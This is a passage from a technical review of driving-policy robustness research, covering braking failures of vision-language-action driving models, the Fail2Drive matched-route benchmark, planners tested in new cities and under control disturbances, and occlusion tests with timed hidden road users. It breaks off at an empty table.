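At 17 km/h, or 4.7 m/s, with 8 metres of free road, the formula gives a required deceleration of 4.7² / 16, or about 1.4 m/s². At 15 km/h with 24 metres free, it gives about 0.35 m/s². Cercola and colleagues report the same range, 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², for the moments when the model needed to act, with the obstacle 8 to 24 metres away. A typical car can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road, so even the upper figure is less than a fifth of that. The formula assumes that braking starts immediately, but a half-second delay in the first example would raise the requirement only to about 2 m/s².

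An inserted vehicle might look unnatural to the model, so the other closed-loop test used one already in the recording. The vehicle ahead either drove on as recorded or stopped at a point on its recorded path. In 24 scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. Compared with the runs in which the other vehicle drove on, Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s, but it made contact in 13 of the 24 scenes rather than none.

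### Guiding the path towards a stop

The remaining question is whether the model's path generator can produce a safe stop. It uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a path over a series of small steps. Cercola and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and added a correction to each step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − ηₖ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the partly formed path and v(xₖ) is the direction in which the network would normally change it. E is a penalty that grows as the path runs beyond a safe stopping point, set a small margin before the near side of the obstacle. Smaller terms in E discourage reversing and sudden changes in acceleration. ∇E is the direction in which E rises fastest, and ηₖ sets the strength of the correction.

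In the main test, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and size from the simulator. Overlaps fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. All remaining overlaps at the first six sites occurred with obstacles at 8 metres.

The range is measured to the obstacle's centre, so the gap between the car and the obstacle is much shorter. If the front of the car is four metres ahead of its reference point and the obstacle extends two metres towards it, a range of 8 metres leaves a gap of only two metres. Stopping from 30 km/h in that gap would take about 17 m/s² of braking, more than twice what a typical car can achieve. Some of the original overlaps at 8 metres were therefore unavoidable and are weak evidence about the model.

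With guidance, closed-loop collisions in the 24 scenes that required braking fell from 13 to none. However, the guidance was always on and very cautious. The median smallest gap to the other vehicle was 18 metres, which would be impractical in ordinary traffic. The results show that the generator can produce a stop when guidance from outside the model sets the stopping point. They don't show that the network had learned when to brake, because a strong enough correction might change almost any path.

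A usable system would have to find the obstacle itself. The researchers trained small add-on networks to estimate, from Alpamayo-1.5's image features, whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was. At the new CARLA sites, guidance based on a simple version reduced overlaps to 28.6%. A version that retained each feature's position in the image reduced them to 11.7%, not far from the 6.0% achieved with exact obstacle positions.

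The estimates did not carry over to AlpaSim's images. After being retrained on those images, the add-on networks could detect vehicles again but had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one. This weakens the claim that perception was not the problem, since the model may encode a vehicle's presence more clearly than whether it is stationary.

The full diagnosis covers only Alpamayo-1.5. Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, which outputs actions in words, such as "decelerate". Its output was to slow down or stop in 12% of cases, whether or not a hazard was present. VaVAM, which plans from video without receiving the car's speed, produced fewer overlapping paths, but it left the road in most closed-loop runs. The models differ in too many ways for these results to show a common cause.

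### Objects inserted into real camera images

Cercola's hazards were all simulated or reconstructed. Other researchers edit real recordings. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removes pedestrians, and *ExceptionDrive* (2026) adds hazards with an image-editing model. Such a model may also change other parts of the picture, and *ExceptionDrive* has no separate geometric check that the camera views agree.

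Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) controlled their tests more tightly in *ReactBench-AD*. They rendered 3D models of people and cars into 4,273 real scenes, kept them consistent across camera views and past frames, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Each object was in, or about to enter, the space that the front of the car carrying the cameras would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects in the front camera image, so they were not hard to recognise.

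The researchers compared the plans each model made with and without the object in view, scoring both as if the object were there. The table shows how much seeing the object raised the share of safe plans, in percentage points, when the car was two seconds from reaching it. DriveWAM and SimWAM build on video-generation models, while the other four are VLA models.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
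|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The Alpamayo results come from a different dataset from the other four, so comparisons between the groups are only approximate. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted more than most, but 62% of its plans were unsafe even in its best case, the standing pedestrian. Using the same stopping formula and a braking limit of 8 m/s², Theodoridis and colleagues found that collisions were unavoidable only when the car would reach the object in half a second, so impossible scenes do not explain the poor results.

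The Alpamayo models' explanations suggest that the causes of failure differ by object. For pedestrians, the text usually changed to an instruction to slow down or stop, but the path did not slow the vehicle enough. This matches Cercola's account. For stationary cars, Alpamayo-1.5's text described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and more often gave a plan to keep a distance from it, as if following traffic. This failure seems to come from misclassifying the situation, even if the model's features encoded the car's presence.

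Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, found a weaker response to more unusual hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in its path in 15.4% of cases, and in both its path and its explanation in 4.6%. These figures are only a rough indication, because there were only 66 scenes and an AI model both painted the hazards and judged the responses.

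Theodoridis's test is open-loop, so it cannot show whether a model would brake harder a moment later. Cercola's closed-loop runs suggest that Alpamayo-1.5 often would not brake hard enough. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry to a driving challenge in AlpaSim, describes a similar problem. In preliminary runs, most collisions that were the car's fault involved a slower or stationary vehicle ahead, and the planned path did not yet include braking.

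Training on ordinary driving may make the problem worse. Theodoridis and colleagues tested ReCogDrive after each of its three training stages, at speeds below 20 km/h. Its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while the benefit of seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The largest fall coincided with a change in the part of the model that generates paths, so training may not be the only cause.

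They then trained the second-stage version of ReCogDrive to brake for objects inserted into the car's path. They calculated a target plan for each scene from a = v²/(2d), with braking capped at 8 m/s². An equal number of scenes had the object beside the path, so that the model could not learn to brake whenever an image looked edited, and an equal number were unedited. Only the path generator changed during training.

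Averaged over all objects and distances, the benefit of seeing the object rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the NAVSIM score barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. The benefit was still 28.1 points for animals, which were not in the new training data. In 308 scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead, the researchers changed only the stated motion of the car, not the images. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The image-processing part had not changed, so it must already have supplied much of the information the path generator needed to brake.

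## Closed-loop tests on matched routes and in new cities

In a matched-route test, the policy drives two versions of a route from start to finish and can correct a bad plan along the way. Most tests that edit objects compare only two plans made at the same moment. Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, contains 100 pairs of matched routes. The success rate of seven learned policies fell by an average of 15 percentage points when one thing about the route changed.

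### How the pairs work

Each pair consists of two drives in CARLA's Town13, 219 metres long on average, with the same start, destination and traffic settings. The familiar route has a standard CARLA scenario or none, and the changed route adds or alters one thing. In one class of pairs, a pedestrian crosses the road on the familiar route and an animal crosses on the changed one. Both drives use the same street, so unfamiliar streets can't explain a difference between them.

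The changes fall into 17 classes and four categories.

| Category | Correct response | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Drive on as normal | Construction site beside the road; construction site in the opposite lane; harmless objects on or near the road; crowd on the pavement; picture of a child or red light on an advertisement or bus stop |
| Steering | Go around the obstacle | Parked cars at odd angles; unusual obstacles; construction sites with parts missing or replaced |
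| Braking | Slow down or stop | Animals; pedestrians emerging from behind unusual objects; a car ahead braking without brake lights; ordinary cars taking the right of way; partly covered stop signs |
| New behaviour | Wait, follow slowly, or stop while passing something | Fully blocked road; wall across the road; pedestrians walking in the lane; pedestrian crossing at a construction site |

Researchers who submit a policy are not allowed to train it on the new scenarios or objects, but they can start from a model pretrained on other data. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each policy with three random seeds and averaged the results.

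They also extended the rule-based expert PDM-Lite to handle the new scenes. Its combined score fell by only 1.7%, from 96.3 to 94.6, so a driver with full knowledge of the scene can complete nearly all of the new scenes.

An expert's failure is weak evidence that a scene is impossible to drive. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine at the edge of the lane, always leaving at least 2.32 metres for a 1.84-metre-wide car. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD, a six-camera policy, passed cleanly in 20 of 36.

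### Reading the scores

Fail2Drive combines the Driving Score and the Success Rate in a harmonic mean (HM), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be:

HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR)

On the changed routes, TransFuser++ had a DS of 75.4 and an SR of 61.1%, so its HM was 2 × 75.4 × 61.1 / 136.5 = 67.5. On the familiar routes it was 80.8. The reported drop is relative to the familiar score, following a formula that *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a language-based driving model, also gives:

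100 × (67.5 − 80.8) / 80.8 = −16.5%

TransFuser++ lost 13.3 points in absolute terms. The benchmark's headline figure, a 22.8% average drop in success rate, is also relative and corresponds to the 15 percentage points mentioned above.

The HM is zero whenever no run succeeds, even if the car completed most of each route. PlanT 2.0's score of 0 at construction sites without cones therefore means only that it failed every run.

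| Policy | Input | SR, familiar (%) | SR, changed (%) | HM, familiar | HM, changed | Relative change in HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One front camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras, combined into a top-down view | 36.3 | 27.6 | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras feeding a language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
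| SimLingo | One front camera feeding a vision-language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and LiDAR | 78.5 | 61.1 | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |

PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, even though it doesn't have to detect anything. SimLingo had the second largest, so starting from a model trained on images and text did not prevent the drop.

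TCP and Orion already fail about half of the familiar routes or more, so their scores have less room to fall, and their small drops are not signs of robustness. Relative changes become almost meaningless when the starting score is very low. UniAD's HM in the steering category rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore base their detailed analysis on the four policies that scored above 70 on the familiar routes.

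The DS fell less than the SR. For TransFuser++, the relative drops were 9.5% in DS and 22.2% in SR. A car that hits one static object and then finishes the route gets a DS of 65 out of 100, but the run counts as a failure in the SR. Driving too slowly can multiply the DS by 0.70, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, but *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on supervising driving policies as they run, does not count it as a failure in the SR. This probably explains why TCP's SR of 39.1% on the familiar routes is higher than its DS of 24.7.

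The next table breaks down the HM on the changed routes by category for the four stronger policies, with the relative change in brackets.

| Policy | Robustness | Braking | Steering | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
| SimLingo | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
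| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

The categories rank in much the same order for all four policies, which makes the ranking more credible than any single figure. Results for individual classes are less certain because the 100 pairs are split among 17 classes, or about six pairs each. Failing one more route in all three runs therefore lowers a class's success rate by about 17 percentage points.

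Three runs are also few for CARLA, because its results can vary even when the seed is fixed. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine's results diverged. This variation could explain a change of a few points in one class, but it is far too small to explain a fall from about 100 to 0.

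### Blocked roads and pedestrians in the lane

In the fully blocked scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's HM fell by 69.5% compared with the same road without a blockage. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but it too sometimes crashed. In one crash, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed.

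Another class puts a large wall across the road, again for 60 seconds. All four policies scored about 100 on the open road and 0 with the wall. In four of the five pairs, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. SimLingo drove towards one of these photographs as if the road continued, and correctly identified a vehicle in it. At another wall, it detected the obstacle, tried to change lanes and crashed.

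It is unclear whether the photographs were a fair test for policies that only have cameras. The expert's success doesn't show that they were, because the expert doesn't use images. In principle, a policy could use its camera to detect a flat picture as the car approaches, because nearby parts of a real road scene grow faster in the image than distant ones, while a flat picture grows almost evenly. A policy that plans from a single image can't measure this growth, although it may still see the edges of the wall.

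The road photographs on the walls cannot explain all the failures, however. PlanT 2.0 gets no images, and the LiDAR on TransFuser++ measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. One of the five pairs uses a wall with a brick pattern instead of a road photograph, and no policy passed that pair either. The photographs could therefore explain only the failures of SimLingo and HiP-AD in the other four pairs. *AutoAgent0* describes a camera-based policy that hit a wall with a road image. With a separate LiDAR obstacle detector added, the car stopped, waited and drove on once the wall was gone.

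In a third class, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car. The policies often drove too close and hit the group when it paused. SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its HM fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It planned to slow down, but its text often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed results.

### Missing signs and unusual obstacles

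The construction sites give better evidence of shortcuts, because the familiar and changed routes require the same manoeuvre. The policies relied on different parts of the site. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones, as its fall from 100 to 0 showed. Removing the warning sign lowered TransFuser++'s HM from 33.2 to 0 and SimLingo's from 75.7 to 56.1.

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ had learned to recognise the LiDAR pattern of CARLA's standard construction site, because the score of SimLingo, which uses only cameras, dropped much less. This is possible, but the two policies differ in many other ways. TransFuser++ also failed most runs with the sign in place, so its drop to 0 is weaker evidence than PlanT 2.0's drop from a perfect score.

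Every policy did poorly on obstacles made from objects that don't usually block the road in CARLA. HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo had HMs between 11 and 12, and TransFuser++ reached 22.8. In one TransFuser++ failure, the obstacle was clearly visible in the LiDAR data, but the policy didn't mark it as an object. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's own objects, so a different graphical style is unlikely to be the main problem.

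Some failures on the changed routes in the steering category may reflect poor general skill. Judging by the reported changes, the four policies had HMs of only about 56 to 68 on the familiar routes. Passing an obstacle is difficult even when it looks as it did in training, because the car has to leave its lane, avoid other traffic and return. Poor general skill alone can't explain the average relative drop of 33.6%, though, because that figure compares each policy with its own score on the matching familiar routes.

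Parked cars at odd angles caused a smaller but noticeable drop. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often perceived these cars as parked at CARLA's default angle. TransFuser++ sometimes avoided them anyway, because the required path differed only slightly.

### What the policies handled well

The policies usually slowed down for unfamiliar things ahead. The average drop across the braking category was 7.2%. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD often detected an animal as a pedestrian and drew the bounding box around its legs, so its response seems to depend partly on whether the animal has long, upright legs like a person's.

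In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the right of way from the self-driving car at a junction. When an ordinary car did the same, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. Both had apparently learned to yield to emergency vehicles rather than to any vehicle about to cross their path.

Snow or stickers on stop signs affected only SimLingo, whose stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs. It still recognised the signs but was penalised for stopping too far from the line. The infraction count alone would have suggested that it missed the signs.

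The policies also ignored most irrelevant objects. The main exceptions were PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, which drove about 10% slower on the changed robustness routes. When a construction site was in the next lane, SimLingo slowed and prepared to change lanes, but then usually drove on. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre, and did the same for a single mailbox on the centre line, where a cone might stand at a CARLA construction site. These closed-loop runs confirm the false reactions that researchers had found by editing PlanT 2.0's object list.

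### Why a new kind of blockage is harder

The only new thing the policy must do to brake for a deer is recognize it. The training recordings contain many pedestrians crossing the road and many examples of the right response, so the network will brake if it treats the deer as a pedestrian.

A policy that fails to notice a construction site beside the road will still drive correctly, so high robustness scores can partly reflect the same failure to notice objects that causes crashes elsewhere. TransFuser++ had the best robustness score, 93.7, but scored 22.8 when an unfamiliar object stood in its lane.

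When the road is completely blocked, the policy must stop and stay stopped for a minute. All obstacles in the training recordings were passable, so a policy that recognises the obstacle has learned to go around it, and one that doesn't recognise it keeps driving, and both responses end in a crash. At 20 decisions a second, stopping for a minute takes 1,200 consecutive decisions in a situation the expert never demonstrated.

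This explanation points to a missing skill as much as to a shortcut. In three of the four classes of new behaviour, the familiar route is an open road, while the fourth class adds a crossing pedestrian to a standard construction site. The category's 53.6% average drop therefore largely reflects the difference between lane-keeping and tasks that the policies never learned. The drop shows that the policies lack a safe default, but it doesn't identify a misleading cue the way removing the cones does.

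Some policies can stop for a blockage they haven't seen before. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and moved them closer together in 12 steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none. They classed the four narrowest gaps as blocked and tested each policy three times at each of them. TransFuser++ and TFv6 stopped in all 12 of these runs and HiP-AD in 11. PlanT 2.0 stopped in at most three, depending on the trained version, and SimLingo never did. Some policies may have done better here than in front of a wall because parked cars are familiar objects and the recordings contain many stops behind vehicles.

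The same experiment exposed a flaw in the Driving Score. The parked cars never moved, so a policy that correctly stopped couldn't finish the route. SimLingo hit them in all 12 runs and still averaged 52.2, while the policies that always stopped averaged about 38 to 41. Fail2Drive avoids this problem by removing its blockages after 60 seconds.

### TFv6 and other later policies

*AutoAgent0* lists Fail2Drive results for several policies that were not in the original comparison. The results for TFv6, the successor to TransFuser++, are the most informative because its developers designed its training to remove several known shortcuts.

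| Policy | SR, familiar (%) | SR, changed (%) | HM, familiar | HM, changed | Relative change in HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0 | 52.7 | 71.9 | 57.4 | −20.2% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | 75.2 | 65.5 | −12.9% |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 85.3 | 74.9 | −12.2% |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 91.7 | 74.8 | −18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 78.3 | −16.1% |

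TFv6 improved on TransFuser++ by 10.9 points on the familiar routes but only 7.3 on the changed ones, so the gap between its scores on the two sets is wider than TransFuser++'s. It failed about 7% of familiar routes and 29% of changed ones. BevAD had almost the same HM as TFv6 on the changed routes, despite scoring 6.4 points lower on the familiar ones. A higher score on standard CARLA scenarios is therefore only a rough guide to performance when something changes.

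Policies with similar total scores can also fail in opposite ways. BridgeDrive, which learned from demonstrations by the same expert used in the vending-machine test, scored slightly higher than TFv6 on Fail2Drive. But it never stopped at the gap between the parked cars, and in one run it pushed a parked car 55 metres. TFv6 stopped and did not go through in 8 of 24 runs where the gap was wide enough. In another test, it did not drive past a vending machine and two bins in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into the lane, while TransFuser++ drove past them in all 36.

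TFv6's caution didn't extend to moving traffic. Bulat and colleagues had the policies turn left across a stream of oncoming cars and measured whether each gap was long enough. Of the 29 gaps that were too short, TFv6 waited at 6, the expert at 13 and TransFuser++ at none.

The researchers combined these results by averaging two rates: how often a policy passed cleanly when there was a safe gap, and how often it stopped when there wasn't. TFv6 scored 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26, while a car that always stopped would score 0.50. The definition of a safe gap includes a margin that the researchers chose, but TFv6 remained the best learned policy and BridgeDrive one of the two worst when they varied that margin.

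Other researchers leave the trained policy unchanged and supervise it. *AutoAgent0* uses a separate detector and fixed rules to check each planned path. If every path fails the check, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or passing on one side. This raised BridgeDrive's HM on the changed routes from 78.3 to 85.5 and UniAD's from 33.9 to 69.1.

In tests with SparseDriveV2, averaged over familiar and changed routes, the rule check alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often stopped with no other plan. Better detection raised the success rate to 74.0%, and recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4%, though collisions rose to 0.145 per route. With true object positions, the success rate reached 90.3%. The detector had extra training on simulated pedestrians and static obstacles,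 and the experiments don't measure how much that training helped.

In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added hand-built driving skills to existing policies and revised the software after studying its runs on Fail2Drive, so the final Fail2Drive scores do not measure performance on unseen scenes. Longest6 is a cleaner test because they kept it out of development. On that benchmark, the DS rose from 22 to 47 for SimLingo and from 25 to 52 for another policy, AutoMoT.

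### Unfamiliar roads and cities

Fail2Drive changes what is on the road, while earlier researchers changed the road itself. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained policies in CARLA's Town01 and tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that weren't right angles, none of which exist in Town01. Two existing methods had completed nearly all routes in the similar Town02, but they succeeded on only 8% and 20% of roundabout runs.

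Filos and colleagues did better by training several models on the same data. They scored each path by the lowest rating any model gave it, then chose the path with the highest score. This avoids paths that one model rates highly but to which another assigns a very low probability. Success on roundabouts rose to 42%. Because the training data contained no roundabouts, the failures may reflect a missing skill rather than a shortcut.

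In July 2026, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues ran a larger test in unfamiliar places, reported in *Shift & Drift*. They took five planners developed for nuPlan, a set of recordings from North America and Singapore, and ran them without retraining in 1,182 scenes from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The planners receive a map and the positions of other road users, not camera images.

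The new scenes come from drone recordings. The researchers cut these into 18-second clips, selected a moving car in each and let the planner take its place after three seconds. Drones record all the road users in a scene from above. A recording made from a car leaves out those the car couldn't see, so a planner that takes a different path may drive through space that was really occupied.

A planner scores zero for a scene if it commits a serious violation. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort. The table gives mean scores out of 100. In the first two columns of scores, other road users repeat their recorded movements. The last two columns use the same setting in the new cities.

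| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities | New cities, cars react | Progress compared with human (%) | Scenes without an at-fault collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 99.1 | 100 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 89.3 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 36.2 | 86.0 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 39.1 | 89.0 |
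| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 48.7 | 78.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 83.3 | 89.3 |

Four of the five planners scored within about four points of each other in the familiar cities, but CaRL led by more than 24 points in the new ones. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped because it trained CaRL to recover from its own mistakes and to optimise for progress and safety rather than match a human path.

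Most of CaRL's lead came from progress, since the other planners often stopped or hesitated. CaRL avoided at-fault collisions no more often than the rule-based planner and barely more often than PLUTO. Only the Diffusion Planner was clearly less safe than CaRL. CaRL's training reward also resembles the benchmark's scoring, which may have given it an advantage.

PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 with replayed traffic to 63.0 when surrounding cars could react, and CaRL's lead over it shrank from 36 points to 7. Some of the poor results for imitation planners may therefore come from replayed cars that couldn't make room for them.

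The new cities also have different road layouts and driving habits from the old ones, and far more pedestrians and cyclists. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work. The results for individual cities don't follow a simple pattern. PLUTO scored only 11.9 in Sindelfingen, which supplied 41% of the scenes, while the Diffusion Planner did better there than in any other new city. The Diffusion Planner's worst score was 21.5 in Munich, 76% below its score in the familiar cities.

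The researchers also relaxed some scoring limits for the new cities. For example, a car could leave the drivable area by up to 3 metres, instead of 0.3, before the violation counted as serious. Under the original limits, the recorded human drivers would have scored about 65 rather than 90, losing points mostly for safe manoeuvres. The planners' scores in the two sets of cities are therefore not exactly comparable, and the drops would probably have been larger under the original limits.

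### Recovery from disturbances

A second part of *Shift & Drift* disturbs the car's controls to see whether the planner can recover. At each step, the simulator adds an error to the planned acceleration and steering rate. In one version, every error is independent of the last, like a constant jitter. In the other, errors persist for a while, like a crosswind:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 2xₖΔt + σ√Δt · εₖ

Here xₖ is the current error, Δt is the length of a step in seconds, σ is the strength of the disturbance and εₖ is a new random number. The second term pulls the error back towards zero, so a disturbance shrinks by about two-thirds in half a second. At the strongest setting, σ is 1.5 for acceleration (in m/s²) and 0.3 for steering (in radians per second). The table gives average scores at that setting over three random seeds, with other road users repeating their recorded movements.

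| Planner | Familiar cities, no errors | Independent errors | Persistent errors | New cities, no errors | New cities, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

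Persistent errors harmed every planner more than independent ones did, even though the formula makes them about half as large on average. Independent errors tend to cancel out, while persistent ones push the car in the same direction for several steps. In one run, the Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane into oncoming traffic. CaRL stayed in its lane under the same kind of disturbance.

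This is the compounding of errors that Ross and colleagues analysed. The imitation planners had trained on artificially shifted positions, but that was evidently not enough to prevent it. CaRL's training had exposed it to the results of its own errors throughout. CaRL is also the only reinforcement-learning planner in the test, so other parts of its design might also contribute to its robustness.

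In Canevaro and colleagues' averages, persistent errors reduced every planner's score by a smaller share in the new cities than in the familiar ones. PlanTF's score fell by 41.6 points in the familiar cities and 10.9 in the new ones. A planner that already makes little progress has a low score to begin with, so unreliable steering can't reduce it as much. The averages therefore don't support the paper's description of new cities and disturbances together as worse than the sum of the two.

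## Tests that control when a hidden road user appears

When a car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, the crash is hard to interpret without knowing how long the car had to react. Researchers have therefore built tests in which they choose when the pedestrian becomes visible and check whether the car could still have avoided the crash.

### How much braking a reaction window requires

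Suppose a car is travelling at speed v and will reach a pedestrian's path W seconds after the pedestrian appears. It has a distance d = vW in which to stop, so the stopping formula a = v²/(2d) becomes

a = v / (2W)

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), a reaction window of 2.0 seconds gives the car 20 metres to stop, which requires moderate braking of 2.5 m/s². A window of 0.5 seconds gives it five metres and requires 10 m/s², more than most cars can achieve.

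These figures ignore reaction delay. If the car starts braking half a second late, it must brake at 3.3 m/s² in the two-second window, and in the half-second window it reaches the pedestrian's path before it starts to brake. The car doesn't always have to stop, though, since arriving slightly later or steering around the pedestrian may be enough. Researchers therefore have to search through possible manoeuvres to find out whether a crash was avoidable.

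In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) searched eight recorded Waymo scenes for the most harmful path that a hidden vehicle could legally take. In six scenes, they found a path that would cause a collision if the car kept to its original plan, but the car could avoid all six collisions by changing its plan. They found no collision in the other two. However, their method chose the car's response using the hidden vehicle's whole path, so the results don't show that the car could have waited until the vehicle came into view to change its plan.

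### How OnCue builds and labels a test

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, control both the moment when a hazard appears and the moment when it would reach the car. They add a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle, called the target, to recorded Waymo traffic as follows:

1. A reference car drives the recorded route using a simple car-following rule. It responds to the recorded traffic but ignores the target. The time at which it reaches a chosen point on the route becomes the contact time.
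2. Subtracting the desired reaction window from the contact time gives the exposure time, when the target should first become visible. The target counts as visible once a straight line from the car's sensor reaches part of it in three consecutive frames.
3. The program works backwards to find a hidden starting position from which the target can reach both the exposure point and the contact point on time, at a realistic speed.
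4. A network trained on recorded traffic generates 64 possible movements through those two points. The program keeps one that stays hidden long enough and matches the requested window to within 0.2 seconds.
5. A search tries up to 1,316 manoeuvres for the reference car, including braking, accelerating, swerving and changing lanes. It starts them at the exposure time and also at the earlier time when the target would have been visible if nothing had hidden it.

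A test is Reactive if at least one manoeuvre is safe when the car begins it at the exposure time. It is Anticipatory if the search finds a safe manoeuvre only from the earlier starting time. If neither starting time gives a safe manoeuvre, the test is Unresolved.

The test has to control when exposure and contact each happen, as well as the window between them. If both happened a second late, the window would stay the same, but a gap in the next lane might have closed. Among the movements that passed the program's checks, 90.1% to 96.6%, depending on the type of target, were within 0.2 seconds of both intended times.

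Ordinary recordings contain too few suitable cases. In 33,648 recordings, Ma and colleagues found only three natural conflicts between the reference car and a hidden road user that met their requirements. The shortest reaction window was 4.0 seconds.

The Reactive label is fairly robust. The search uses the future movements of all traffic and acts without delay, which no real policy can do, but 378 of the 484 Reactive tests still had a safe manoeuvre after a half-second delay. The Anticipatory label is less certain, because a manoeuvre outside the fixed list might have been safe. The label also depends on the reference car's speed, since about half of the Anticipatory tests with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive when Ma and colleagues reduced that car's desired speed by 20%.

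An older method of selecting occlusion tests keeps many avoidable crashes. Dykhne (2024), in *Automated Generation of Dynamic Occlusion-Caused Collisions*, generated scenes with hidden vehicles and kept those in which the planner crashed only when its view was blocked. Ma and colleagues applied this filter to 515 of their own scenes. The filter kept 56, but in 35 of those the reference car still had a safe manoeuvre after the hazard appeared, so a crash that happens only when the view is blocked can still result from a poor reaction.

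### What happened when planners had more time

Ma and colleagues then gave three planners reaction windows of one, two and three seconds in the same traffic situations. IDM-base uses much the same car-following rule as the reference car, but also responds to the target once it is visible. PDM-Closed, also rule-based, generates several paths and scores each by simulating the result. LatentDriver is a neural network trained on Waymo recordings. All three receive the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so flaws in rendering cannot explain their crashes.

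The table gives the percentage of situations that ended in a collision when the window was one second. The number in brackets is the change, in percentage points, when the window was three seconds.

| Planner | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
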